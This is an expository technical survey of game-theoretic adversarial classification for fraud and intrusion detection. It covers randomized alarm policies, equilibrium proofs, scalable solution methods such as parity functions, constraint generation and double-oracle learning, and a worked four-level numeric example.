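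The solution is a minimax policy, and *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* proves that the defender must play such a policy at any Nash equilibrium. False alarms cost the defender money without benefiting the attacker, so the game is not zero-sum. But the attacker has no control over false alarms, so adding their cost to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing which attack is best.

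If the defender is unsure what the attacker wants, the program has a separate gain cap for each type of attacker, weighted by how likely that type is, and a separate constraint for each combination of type and input. With five types and 20 features, there are about 5.2 million constraints on attack gains.

### What still doubles with every feature

With ten features and one type of attacker, the program has 1,025 unknowns and is easy to solve. With 30 features, it has over a billion. At eight bytes per alarm probability, the finished policy alone then takes up about 8.6 gigabytes. Ten more features would raise that to 8.8 terabytes.

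The program needs *f*(*x*), the frequency of each normal input. The defender has to estimate it from records, and adding memory does not provide more of them. The set of credit card payments contains 284,807 transactions. Even if no two were alike, they would cover less than 0.03% of the inputs that 30 yes-or-no features allow. At Axelsson's installation, with 100,000 events a day, recording as many events as there are possible inputs would take 29 years.

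An input that is missing from the records gets an estimated frequency of zero, so the program assigns no penalty to a false alarm on it. An optimal solution may then flag every such input with probability 1. When there are many features, many normal inputs tend to be new combinations of them, and the real false-alarm rate will then be much higher than the program predicts. Bounds on how fast a defender can learn a separate alarm probability for each input also get worse as the number of inputs grows.

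*Scalable Optimal Classifiers* avoids this growth by showing that it is enough to use thresholds on a suitable summary of the input. Other researchers have kept the full input and looked for policies that are short to describe or quick to find.

### A short list of rules is nearly as good

Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that a player in a large zero-sum game can do almost as well as possible with a short list of fixed choices, picking one from the list with equal probability each time. (Althöfer found the same result independently.) If the attacker has *N* options, the defender needs a list of at most

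*k* = ln(*N*) ÷ (2ε²)

rules, rounded up, where the same rule may appear more than once. The defender's expected loss is then within ε of the optimum, measured as a fraction of the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs in the game.

With *n* yes-or-no features, *N* is 2^*n* and ln(*N*) is about 0.69*n*, so the list grows only in proportion to the number of features. For 30 features and a permitted error ε of 0.05, the formula gives 20.79 ÷ 0.005, or 4,159 rules. Doubling the features to 60 doubles the list to 8,318. Keeping 30 features but halving ε to 0.025 quadruples the list to 16,636.

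The proof starts with an optimal policy and draws a list of *k* rules from it at random. For any one input that the attacker might send, the chance that the average loss over these rules exceeds the expected loss by more than ε is at most *e*^(−2*k*ε²), by a standard inequality. Multiplying this by *N* bounds the expected number of inputs for which the loss is that high. Once *k* is large enough, this number is less than 1, so at least one possible list has no such inputs. With a slightly longer list, almost any draw works. For 30 features, a random list of 5,080 rules has such an input less than 1% of the time.

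The error is a fraction of the full range of payoffs, so a 5% error can be large in practice. If losses range from 0 to 1,000 and the best policy loses 10 on average, an ε of 0.05 allows an extra loss of 50. Reducing that extra loss to 1 would require about 10 million rules.

If the defender can use any alarm rule, an even shorter list is enough. The defender can round every alarm probability up to the next multiple of 0.05. Twenty nested rules, each chosen with probability 0.05, produce these rounded probabilities exactly, however many features there are. The attacker gains no more than before, and each normal input's alarm probability rises by less than 0.05. Lipton and Young's theorem is more useful when the defender can use only certain rules, such as filters small enough to run quickly. These may not include the nested rules, but the theorem still guarantees a short list that is nearly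 as good as the best mixture of the permitted rules.

The guarantee is much weaker for the attacker, whose list has to grow with the logarithm of the number of *alarm rules*. For 30 features and the same ε, the formula gives a list of about 149 billion entries, although there are only about a billion possible inputs.

A short list of alarm rules can still take up a lot of space. An arbitrary rule on 30 yes-or-no features takes one bit per possible input, or 134 megabytes in total, and each extra feature doubles that. The list is only practical if each rule has a compact formula. The proof also doesn't show how to find the list, because it starts by sampling from the optimal policy, which the defender is trying to find. Lipton and Young mention simple algorithms that build such lists from the payoff table, but here that table has one row for every possible alarm rule.

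### Fewer numbers and fewer constraints

The year after Vorobeychik and Li studied the choice between two classifiers, *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) examined how to choose alarm probabilities across all inputs. The paper separates two steps that an ordinary classifier combines. The first uses data only to infer what attackers prefer. The second decides how often to act on each input, given how attackers will respond and any operational constraints, such as a limit on inspections. This second step leads to a linear program too large to solve directly, so the paper shrinks it in two ways.

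It writes the policy in terms of *parity functions* to reduce the number of unknowns. A parity function takes a chosen set of features and returns +1 if an even number of them are "yes" and −1 if an odd number are. Any function of *n* yes-or-no features is a weighted sum of the 2^*n* parity functions, so this reduces the number of unknowns only if a few of them are enough.

For example, suppose a shop is suspicious of an order when either the card or the delivery address is foreign, but not both. It wants to flag such orders with probability 0.9 and all others with probability 0.1. The alarm probability is then

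*a*(*x*) = 0.5 − 0.4 × parity(card foreign, address foreign).

Two numbers describe the whole policy, even if the shop records 28 other features of each order and there are over a billion possible inputs. With 30 features, there are 466 parity functions that involve at most two features and 4,526 that involve at most three.

There is still a constraint for every input that an attacker might send. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* deals with these by *constraint generation*:

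1. Solve the program with constraints for only a few attack inputs.
2. Find the attacker's best response to the resulting policy.
3. If this response earns more than the gain cap, add a constraint for it and solve again. Otherwise, stop.

When the procedure stops, the attacker's best input is within the cap, so the constraints left out also hold. The defender can also stop early and still know how far the policy could be from the best one of the same form. The smaller program has fewer constraints, so its expected loss is never higher than that of the full program. The policy's expected loss is therefore at most *p* × (gain from the best response − *G*) higher than that of the best policy. If the cap *G* is 4, the best response gains 4.5 and one input in 1,000 is an attack (*p* = 0.001), the difference is at most 0.0005 per input.

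Constraint generation would work badly if every input had its own alarm probability. The defender would set that probability to zero for any input without a constraint, so the attacker would move from one unguarded input to the next, and the defender might have to add millions of constraints. With parity functions, a constraint on one input changes the weights, and so the alarm probabilities of many other inputs.

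Finding the attacker's best response is the difficult step, since it is a search over 2^*n* inputs. Even if the policy uses only parities of two features, the search can be as hard as the max-cut problem, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. An approximate search may miss the best attack, and the defender would then stop too early with a policy that is weaker than it appears.

### When analysts can investigate only some alarms

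The reduction to alarm probabilities also assumes that the defender can use any combination of alarms. If analysts have time to check only one of three inputs, the three probabilities can total at most 1, which rules out the 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in the earlier example. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* sets no such limit, and only the penalty for false alarms gives the defender a reason to raise fewer. The paper notes that limited resources make many other security games NP-hard.

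Tong and colleagues studied a game in which an existing detector has raised many alarms, most of them false, and the defender can investigate only some of them. In each period, the defender chooses which alarms to investigate and the attacker chooses which attacks to carry out, each within a budget. The attacker knows the defender's policy, the alarms still waiting and the results of past investigations, but not which alarms the defender will randomly select in the current period. The defender catches an attack by investigating any alarm that the attack triggered.

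The first test used Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection system, on network traffic recorded in 2017. Multiplying the false alarms from the ten ordinary desktops by 100, to represent a larger network, gave an average of 91,800 false alarms of seven types every half hour. In one setting, the defender could investigate 1,000 of them, or about 1%.

One of the attacks, a web attack, raised six alarms of a type that also produced about 1,600 false ones. If the defender uses all 1,000 investigations on a sample of this type, the chance that the sample includes none of the six alarms, and the defender misses the attack, is about 0.3%. But the defender would never find a denial-of-service attack that raised 24 alarms, all of a different type. If the defender instead splits the investigations evenly among the seven types, the defender misses the web attack about 57% of the time.

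There are about 2 × 10^17 ways to divide up to 1,000 investigations among seven types. A policy has to specify one of them for every combination of alarm counts that might arise, so Tong and colleagues could not even write the possible policies down, let alone put them all into a linear program. They used a *double oracle* method, which is like constraint generation but adds options for both players:

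1. Start with one simple policy for each side.
2. Solve the small game between the policies found so far, which gives each side a random mixture of its own policies.
3. Train a new policy for each side that does as well as possible against the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies and repeat until neither side gains appreciably.

The third step uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network improves by trial and error in a simulation. The defender's network takes in the seven alarm counts and outputs a share of the budget for each alarm type. It therefore has seven outputs, whereas a table of all possible choices would need 2 × 10^17 entries. The attacker's network outputs a probability for each attack, scaled to fit the attack budget on average, which gives the attacker slightly more freedom than a strict budget would.

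The method is not guaranteed to finish, because there are infinitely many possible policies, but in the experiments it took fewer than 15 rounds. The defender's final policy therefore mixed at most 15 networks.

In the intrusion test, the defender lost 50% less than with an even split of the budget. The even split did much better than Suricata's built-in priorities, which are fixed and therefore easy to evade. Misjudging the attacker's budget raised losses by only about 5%.

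The second test used the credit card data, with three types of alarm and three types of fraud. The trained policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives, which included the earlier game-theoretic methods GAIN and RIO. GAIN and RIO sometimes did worse than an even split because they plan for one period at a time. RIO beat the trained policy by 8% to 13% when the attacker greedily chose the most damaging attacks, but a more careful attacker could make RIO's results nearly 18% worse when the defender's budget was large.

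The main results depend on how good the simulated attacker was. Tong and colleagues trained it with the same kind of reinforcement learning as the defender, so a real attacker might find a better response and do more damage than the tests showed. They also left one of eight representative attacks out of the intrusion test because it raised no alarms in Suricata, so no choice of which alarms to investigate could have caught it.

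Tong and colleagues' policies also use only part of the information in the input. They note that every distinct sequence of alarms could in principle be its own type, but they found it crucial for scalability to group similar alarms. In the intrusion test, the defender's network received only the seven counts as input.

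## Choosing the summary that triggers the alarm

Tong and colleagues grouped alarms into seven types so that a neural network could handle them, and Lisý and colleagues started from a single score. Either summary could discard information the defender needs, because inputs with the same summary must have the same alarm probability. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender can do as well with only thresholds on the reward the attacker would get from an input as with the full input.

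### Payoffs when the attacker keeps the reward

In their model, an attack with input *x* earns the attacker a reward *R*(*x*), and an alarm costs the attacker a fixed amount *d*. The attacker keeps the reward even if the alarm sounds, so sending *x* earns on average

*R*(*x*) − *d* × *a*(*x*),

where *a*(*x*) is the alarm probability as before. This fits attacks that the defender discovers too late to undo. By the time an app store removes a malicious app, for example, its owner has already made money from advertisements and users' personal data, and the alarm only takes away future earnings. It does not fit spam, because a filter that catches a message prevents anyone from reading it.

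The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also pays *c* for each false alarm. If a share *p* of inputs are attacks and the attacker sends *x*, the defender's average loss per input is

*p* × (*R*(*x*) − *d* × *a*(*x*)) + (1 − *p*) × *c* × (sum over all *y* of *f*(*y*) × *a*(*y*)),

where *f*(*y*) is the share of normal inputs equal to *y*. Catching an attack is therefore worth *d* to the defender, who avoids the harm that the attacker would have gone on to do.

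### Why thresholds on the reward are enough

The proof works out what the alarm probabilities must look like at a Nash equilibrium. It starts with inputs that normal users send.

1. The defender never flags an input that attackers never send. An alarm on it would catch nobody and would sometimes be false, so the defender would do better to drop it.
2. More rewarding inputs raise an alarm at least as often as less rewarding ones. Suppose an alarm costs the attacker 10 and two inputs are worth 4 and 7. If both sometimes raise an alarm, attackers must be sending both, which they will do only if both earn the same on average. The alarm probability of the input worth 7 must then be exactly 0.3 higher. If only one of them ever raises an alarm, it must be the one worth 7, because nobody would risk an alarm for 4 when 7 was safe.
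3. Any set of alarm probabilities that rises with the reward is a mixture of thresholds, because the nested rules described earlier are then thresholds on the reward. If inputs worth 2, 4 and 7 have alarm probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.4, for example, the three rules are to flag everything worth 4 or more, to flag only inputs worth 7, and to flag nothing.

Inputs that normal users never send need separate treatment, because an alarm on them is never false. If attackers used such an input, the defender would flag it every time, and attackers would do better with any more rewarding input, even if that was always flagged too. Attackers therefore avoid it unless it is the most rewarding input of all, in which case the defender can always flag it. The defender can give any other such input the same alarm probability as the next more rewarding one, which keeps the probabilities rising with the reward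 and changes nobody's payoff.

So every Nash equilibrium of the full game has a counterpart in which the defender uses only thresholds on the reward. Both equilibria have the same attacker strategy, the same payoffs for both sides, and the same alarm probability for every input that normal users send.

With |*V*| possible inputs, the number of candidate rules falls from 2^|*V*| to |*V*| + 1. The previous section had equally few nested rules, but the defender needed to know the alarm probabilities to order the inputs. Here the rewards determine the order, so the defender can list the candidate rules before solving anything. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,025 candidates instead of about 1.8 × 10^308.

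### Inputs that share a reward

Inputs with the same reward get the same alarm probability, so the defender needs only one threshold for each distinct reward, plus the rule that never raises an alarm. Dritsoula and colleagues give the example of an intruder who, at each time step, either attacks one of several servers or does nothing. With three servers, the intruder has four options per step and 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences over 20 steps.

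Suppose the reward depends on how many times the intruder hits each server but not on the order. There are then (23 × 22 × 21) ÷ 6 = 1,771 different profiles, one for each way to divide 20 steps among four options, so the defender needs at most 1,772 rules. (The paper's formula gives 10,626 because it counts one option too many.) If hits on the three servers are worth 1, 2 and 3 and the rewards add up, there are only 61 possible totals, from 0 to 60, so the defender needs at most 62 rules.

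### Why the summary is not how unusual an input looks

Many detectors flag inputs that are rare among normal users, since an alarm on a rare input is seldom false. Suppose a bank sees four kinds of payment. A large payment is worth 6 to a thief, a small one is worth nothing, and the thief loses 10 if an alarm sounds.

| Payment | Share of normal payments | Worth to a thief | Alarm probability, ranking by reward | Alarm probability, ranking by rarity |
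|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small domestic | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large domestic | 19% | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Small foreign | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Large foreign | 1% | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the bank flags large payments with probability 0.6, the thief has nothing to gain. The bank then flags 12% of normal payments if it ranks payments by reward. Ranking them by rarity raises this to 18%, because small foreign payments are rarer than large domestic ones and the bank must flag them at least as often.

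The bank would gain nothing by flagging large foreign payments more often than large domestic ones, even though the extra false alarms would annoy few customers. The thief would send only large domestic payments and earn as much as before.

Attackers' behaviour also removes any information that rarity might have held. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that, at equilibrium, for every input with an alarm probability strictly between 0 and 1,

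share of attacks that use *x* = ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (*c* ÷ *d*) × *f*(*x*).

Over this contested range, attackers use each input in proportion to how often it occurs normally. The *likelihood ratio*, which is an input's share of attacks divided by its share of normal inputs, is therefore the same throughout the range. In the bank's case, the thief sends large domestic payments 19 times as often as large foreign ones, just as customers do.

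The formula holds because a defender who flags an input only some of the time must be indifferent between flagging it and letting it through. Suppose one payment in 1,000 comes from a thief, catching the thief gains the bank 10, and a false alarm costs it 0.02. The constant factor is then 999 × 0.02 ÷ 10, or about 2. Large domestic payments make up about 38% of what the thief sends and large foreign ones about 2%, and the rest are small payments that earn nothing. Among both domestic and foreign large payments, one in 501 is an attack. At that rate, the bank breaks even by flagging them, because it gains 10 from catching one thief and loses 0.02 on each of 500 false alarms. If more than one in 501 large foreign payments were attacks, the bank would flag all of them and the thief would stop sending them.

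Records of past attacks may look quite different from attacks by people who have adapted to the detector. If the past attackers had not adapted, they would not have copied normal users, so a detector trained on those records could learn to rely on how unusual an input is, which stops being informative once attackers adapt.

### When an alarm takes the reward away

A fixed penalty is a strong assumption. Dritsoula and colleagues themselves mention tax audits, where the fine usually depends on the amount misreported. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* calls it unreasonable to assume that attackers keep the reward when caught in many applications, such as bank fraud. It uses the more general payoffs from the previous section's linear program, where the gain from an undetected attack and the loss from a detected one can both vary freely by input.

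As in that program, each type of attacker *i* has its own gain *g*ᵢ(*x*), loss *l*ᵢ(*x*) and gain cap *G*ᵢ. To hold type *i* to its cap on input *x*, the defender needs an alarm probability of at least (*g*ᵢ(*x*) − *G*ᵢ) ÷ (*g*ᵢ(*x*) + *l*ᵢ(*x*)). The cheapest policy that holds every type to its cap uses the largest of these values:

*a*(*x*) = the maximum over all types *i* of (*g*ᵢ(*x*) − *G*ᵢ) ÷ (*g*ᵢ(*x*) + *l*ᵢ(*x*)), or 0 if that is negative.

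In the earlier model, the gain is *R*(*x*) and the loss is *d* − *R*(*x*), so the denominator is always *d* and the alarm probability rises linearly with the reward. If a thief gains the full payment when it goes through and loses nothing when the bank blocks it, the formula becomes 1 − *G* ÷ amount. If the cap *G* is €50, the bank flags payments of €100 with probability 0.5 and payments of €1,000 with probability 0.95.

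The defender needs only policies that follow the formula. Under any policy, each type has a maximum gain, which we can call its cap. On every input, the policy's alarm probability must be at least as high as the formula gives for these caps, because otherwise some type could gain more than its cap. Switching to the formula keeps every type within its cap and never adds false alarms. The defender therefore only has to find the best cap for each type. With five types and 30 yes-or-no features, that means choosing five numbers instead of over a billion.

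With several types of attacker, some combinations of caps cannot be met exactly, because the alarms needed to hold one type to its cap may push another's earnings below its own. The paper proves that at the best combination, each type's most profitable attack earns exactly its cap.

### The alarm probability as the summary

With these payoffs, ranking the inputs by reward alone no longer gives the right order. Suppose there is one type of attacker, who either gains 100 or loses 100 with input A, and either gains 80 or loses 20 with input B.

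| Gain cap | Alarm probability of A | Alarm probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 70 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The defender should flag B more often than A under the lower cap and less often under the higher one, so the order depends on how much the defender is willing to let attackers gain. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers* therefore uses the alarm probability as the summary. The defender computes *a*(*x*) from the formula and, as with the nested rules, compares it with a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Lisý and colleagues had to work out how often to use each threshold, but here the draw is always uniform, so the defender only has to choose the caps.

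The same summary works when attackers want opposite things. In one of the paper's test games, inputs are numbered from 0 to 100, and an undetected input *r* is worth *r* to one type of attacker and 100 − *r* to the other. For simplicity, suppose that gain and loss always add up to 100 and that both caps are 60. The alarm probability is then zero from 40 to 60 and rises steadily towards both ends, reaching 0.4 at 0 and at 100. A threshold of 0.2 flags all inputs up to 20 and from 80 upwards, which no single threshold on either type's reward could do.

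If gains and losses are weighted sums of the features, each of these rules is a set of linear classifiers, one for each attacker type, and the alarm sounds if any of them flags the input. A conventional linear classifier can then be the right choice against a single attacker type. If gains and losses aren't weighted sums, a linear boundary can lower the defender's payoff however well it is trained.

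Attackers' imitation of normal users also takes a more general form. With one type of attacker and a false-alarm cost *c*(*x*) that may vary between inputs, the contested inputs satisfy

(share of attacks that use *x*) × (*g*(*x*) + *l*(*x*)) = ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × *c*(*x*) × *f*(*x*).

The likelihood ratio is now flat only if the cost of a false alarm is proportional to what is at stake for the attacker. If the thief loses nothing when the bank blocks a payment, and every false alarm costs the bank the same, the likelihood ratio for a €1,000 payment is a tenth of the ratio for a €100 payment, yet the bank should flag the larger payment nearly twice as often. Ranking payments by how likely they are to be attacks would put them in exactly the wrong order. If false alarms on larger payments cost proportionally more, as the paper assumes in its credit card example, the ratio is flat again.

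### What a VC dimension of 1 means

The *VC dimension* of a family of rules (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures how flexible the family is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every combination of "alarm" and "no alarm". Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible inputs, and the family of all alarm rules can produce every combination on all of them, so its VC dimension is 1,024.

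For any given caps, the threshold rules in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers* have a VC dimension of 1. Suppose two inputs have alarm probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 flags both, 0.3 flags only the first, and 0.5 flags neither. No threshold flags only the second, so the rules can't produce all four combinations.

A very flexible family can fit chance patterns in a small data set, while a family with a VC dimension of 1 has little capacity to do so. The paper concludes that strategic attackers make the defender's learning problem easier because their choices follow from their payoffs, whereas the best rule against attackers who do not adapt could be any rule. It adds that there was no reason to expect such a simple family to be enough.

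The figure of 1 applies only once the caps are fixed. In the example above, a defender who has not yet chosen between caps of 40 and 70 could end up flagging only B or only A, so all four combinations are still possible. Most of the remaining flexibility therefore comes from choosing the caps, for instance by fitting them to data.

### A summary imposed to keep the analysis manageable

Researchers often fix the summary first and then look for the best way to use it. In *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018) consider a defender who receives a long sequence of symbols and must decide which of two sources produced it. For example, the defender might want to know whether an image came from a particular camera. The attacker can alter the sequence, up to a limit on the average distortion per symbol.

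To make the problem tractable, Tondi and colleagues let the defender's decision depend only on how often each symbol occurs. For 20 symbols from an alphabet of four, this reduces 1.1 trillion sequences to 1,771 profiles. The reduction is the same in the server example, but there it followed from the attacker's rewards. Symbol frequencies hold all the relevant information about a source that draws each symbol independently, but the authors acknowledge that an attacker's alterations may not be independent, so the order of the symbols could matter.

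Under this restriction, one attack is provably the best possible against every detector of this kind, as measured by how fast the error probabilities shrink as sequences get longer. The attacker randomly picks a permitted combination of counts for how many symbols of each kind to change into every other kind, then randomly picks a sequence that fits those counts. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector or either source.

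A random choice is good enough because the number of combinations grows only as a power of the sequence's length, *n*, while the error probabilities shrink exponentially. With two symbols and a sequence of 1,000, choosing at random reduces the attacker's chance of success by a factor of at most about a million. At that length, an error probability that shrinks as *e*^(−0.05*n*) is already about 2 × 10^−22, so over long sequences this factor hardly affects how fast the error probability shrinks.

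The defender also has a rule that is best in this sense against every attack, provided that the false-alarm probability has to shrink at a set exponential rate. If attackers alter only attack sequences and leave normal ones alone, the rule amounts in the long run to a fixed test that raises the alarm when the symbol frequencies are too far from normal. The right summary is then how unusual the input looks, and randomizing adds nothing. In this game, every missed attack counts the same and a failed attack carries no penalty for the attacker. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues found that a fixed rule does as well as a random one under these same conditions. Attackers can also move only a limited distance towards normal behaviour, so they cannot copy it at will.

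Whether detection can work depends on how far apart the normal and attack sources are. Tondi and colleagues measure this by the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average change that turns one distribution into the other. If ones make up 50% of the symbols in normal sequences and 70% in attack sequences, and distortion is the share of symbols changed, the distance is 0.2. An attacker who can change one symbol in five can then make attack sequences look normal, and no detector that uses only symbol frequencies can make both false alarms and missed attacks shrink exponentially. If the attacker can also alter normal sequences to cause false alarms, the two distortion limits add up, so changing one symbol in ten in each kind of sequence is enough.

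### Attackers who choose only a distribution

Attackers sometimes have even less control over what the defender sees. In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, Yasodharan and Loiseau let the attacker choose a probability distribution from a permitted set, but not the individual samples drawn from it. Some distributions carry a larger penalty for the attacker than others. The defender sees all *n* samples and then decides once whether to raise the alarm.

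The permitted set does not include the distribution of normal behaviour, so the attacker cannot make the likelihood ratio the same for every sequence. At equilibrium, the defender can use a *likelihood ratio test*, which raises the alarm if the observed sequence is sufficiently more probable under the attacker's strategy than under normal behaviour. The test does not depend on the attacker's reward from a particular sequence, because the attacker did not choose the sequence.

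As the number of samples *n* grows, the attacker settles on the distribution that carries the smallest penalty for them. Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that the defender's errors then shrink exponentially, at the same rate as if the defender had known the attacker would use that distribution. In one example, each sample is 0 or 1, and normal users produce a 1 half the time. Attackers can choose any probability of producing a 1 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 0.8 carries the smallest penalty. The error shrinks roughly as *e*^(−0.054*n*), so every 100 extra samples reduce it by a factor of about 220.

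This result requires that no permitted distribution be closer to normal behaviour than to the attacker's cheapest choice. In a second example, attackers could choose any probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.9 was the cheapest. The condition fails because 0.6 is closer to normal behaviour, at 0.5, than to 0.9. The measured rate was about 0.032 rather than the 0.111 given by the formula, so every 100 extra samples reduced the error by a factor of about 25 instead of 66,000. Attackers chose a higher-cost distribution because it was so much harder to detect.

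### What breaks without the assumptions

Thresholds on the reward work only if the defender knows what each input is worth to the attacker. Suppose an alarm lowers the attacker's payoff by 10, the gain cap is 3, and the defender thinks an input is worth 4, so gives it an alarm probability of 0.1. If the input is really worth 8, the attacker gains 8 − 1 = 7 on average, which exceeds the cap by 4, the same amount by which the defender underestimated the input. Planning for several types of attacker helps only if the real attacker resembles one of them.

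The defender's losses from attacks also have to be proportional to the attacker's gains, as they are for a bank that bears a fixed fraction of every theft. But suppose two attacks are each worth 6 to the attacker, while the defender loses 6 from one and 60 from the other. A threshold on the reward flags both equally often, so the attacker has no reason to choose the less harmful one. Dritsoula and colleagues note that this difference in harm changes the defender's losses in their model but not the equilibrium strategies, because an alarm does not undo the harm. A defender who can commit to a policy in advance could do better than any threshold on the reward alone by flagging the more harmful attack slightly more often, which would steer attackers towards the other one.

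When the attacker's gains match the defender's losses, the equilibrium policy limits the defender's expected loss whether or not the attacker is rational. But a defender can often do better against an automated script that never adapts. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers* suggests adjusting the false-alarm cost of the inputs that such scripts send, since some alarms on those inputs will catch an attack. If the adjusted cost is negative, the defender should flag the input every time. How often past attackers sent an input matters here, because these attackers will keep sending it.

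Finally, attackers must be free to choose any input, and the input must reveal what the attack is worth. If thieves cannot imitate large domestic payments, for example, the likelihood ratio again helps to tell them apart from the customers who make those payments. If some attackers can reach inputs that others cannot, the defender has to treat those groups as separate types. The defender is in a worse position if an attacker can disguise a valuable attack as a worthless input, because a threshold on the apparent reward will let the attack through.

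## Setting the alarm probabilities: a worked example

If there is one type of attacker and the defender knows what each input is worth to that attacker, the defender only has to choose the gain cap *G*. The formula in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers* then gives every alarm probability. With four kinds of input, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### Finding the best gain cap

Suppose attacks come in four levels. A missed attack is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 to the attacker, depending on its level, and the defender loses the same amount. An attack that raises an alarm is worth 0 and does no harm. Normal inputs fall on the four levels with frequencies of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. One input in ten is an attack, and the defender loses 1 for each false alarm.

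For attacks that are worth nothing if caught, the formula gives level *r* an alarm probability of

*a*(*r*) = 1 − *G*/*r*, or 0 if that is negative.

A cap of 0 means flagging everything, and a cap of 4 means flagging nothing. To find the best cap in between, it helps to think of 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks and 900 are normal. Raising the cap by 1 lets each attack gain 1 more, so it costs the defender 100. In return, the alarm probability falls by 1/*r* at every level above the cap. Going from a cap of 1 to a cap of 2, for example, avoids

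900 × (0.25/2 + 0.10/3 + 0.05/4) ≈ 154

false alarms.

| Change in the cap | Extra harm from attacks | False alarms avoided | Change in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100 | 694 | −594 |
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 154 | −54 |
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 41 | +59 |
| 3 to 4 | 100 | 11 | +89 |

The defender should raise the cap until the loss stops falling, which happens at *G* = 2. Fractional caps are no better, because the loss changes at a constant rate between neighbouring levels and so is always lowest at one of the levels or at 0.

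| Level | Share of normal inputs | Alarm probability | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 10% | 1/3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5% | 1/2 | 2 |

False alarms occur on 0.10 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 1/2 = 5.8% of normal inputs. The defender's expected loss per input is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 from attacks and 0.9 × 0.0583 = 0.0525 from false alarms, or 0.2525 in total.

### The best fixed rule

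Against a fixed rule, the attacker sends the most valuable attack that the rule lets through. Flagging anything less valuable than that only adds false alarms, so just five of the sixteen possible rules are worth considering.

| Levels flagged | Attacker's gain | Normal inputs flagged | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 100% | 0.900 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 40% | 0.460 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 15% | 0.335 |
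| 4 only | 3 | 5% | 0.345 |
| None | 4 | 0% | 0.400 |

The best of these flags levels 3 and 4. It limits the attacker's gain to 2, as the random policy does, but its false alarm rate is 15%. The random policy's loss is about 25% lower, entirely because it raises fewer false alarms. The defender doesn't need to flag level 4 every time, because an attack worth 4 that gets through half the time is no better for the attacker than one worth 2 that always gets through.

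### The same policy as a draw among three rules

To run the policy, the defender can draw one of three fixed rules for each input.

| Levels flagged | Chance | Expected loss if used every time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1/3 | 0.335 |
| 4 only | 1/6 | 0.345 |
| None | 1/2 | 0.400 |

These chances add up to the required alarm probabilities: 1/3 at level 3 and 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 at level 4.

Used alone, each of the three rules gives the defender a loss of at least 0.335, and half the time the detector is effectively off. If attackers could see each draw, they would choose level 2, 3 or 4 to match the rule drawn and gain 3.17 on average. The defender would then lose 0.369, the average of the three losses weighted by the probability of each rule. Keeping the draw secret cuts the attackers' gain to 2 and the defender's loss to 0.2525.

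A simpler policy achieves about four fifths of the possible saving over the best fixed rule. The defender tosses a fair coin to decide whether to flag both levels 3 and 4 or flag nothing. The attacker still gains at most 2, but false alarms rise to 7.5% and the loss rises to 0.2675.

### What attackers send

The attacker's payoff is 2 at levels 2, 3 and 4, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one of these levels over another. At a Nash equilibrium, though, the attacker must mix them in proportions that give the defender no reason to change the policy.

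Of 1,000 inputs, 900 are again normal, and 90 of those are at level 3. Flagging every input at that level would therefore cause 90 false alarms, for a loss of 90. This breaks even only if attackers send 30 attacks at level 3, each worth 3. At level 4 there are 45 normal inputs, so breaking even requires 45 ÷ 4 = 11.25 attacks, each worth 4.

The remaining 58.75 of the 100 attacks go to level 2, since level 1 earns the attacker only 1. The attacker's mix is about 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11 on levels 2, 3 and 4. Flagging level 2 would prevent 117.5 in harm but cause 225 in losses from false alarms, so the defender never flags it. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* proves in general that wherever the alarm probability is 0, the harm that alarms would prevent cannot exceed the losses from false alarms.

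### Why the catch rate is a poor guide

A third of the 30 attacks at level 3 raise an alarm, as do half of the 11.25 at level 4, so the defender catches 15.6 attacks in 100. There are also 52.5 false alarms for every 1,000 inputs, so fewer than one alarm in four is real.

These figures would look dreadful in a product test, but the attacks that get through are mostly small. Per 100 attacks, the attacker collects 58.75 × 2 from level 2, 20 × 3 from level 3 and 5.625 × 4 from level 4. That comes to 200, or 2 per attack, against 4 if there were no detector. The alarms reduce the harm mainly by making large attacks a bad bet, and an attack that nobody attempts doesn't appear in the catch rate. (The cap applies to each attempt, so an attacker who can keep trying may gain more in total.)

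Choosing the policy with the higher catch rate can increase the expected loss. Suppose the defender lowers the alarm probability at level 4 from 0.50 to 0.45. An attacker's expected gain at level 4 is now 0.55 × 4 = 2.2, more than at any other level, so every attacker switches to it. The detector then catches 45% of attacks, nearly three times as many as before, and the false alarm rate falls slightly, to 5.6%. Yet the expected loss rises from 0.2525 to 0.270 because the attacks that get through are now all worth 4.

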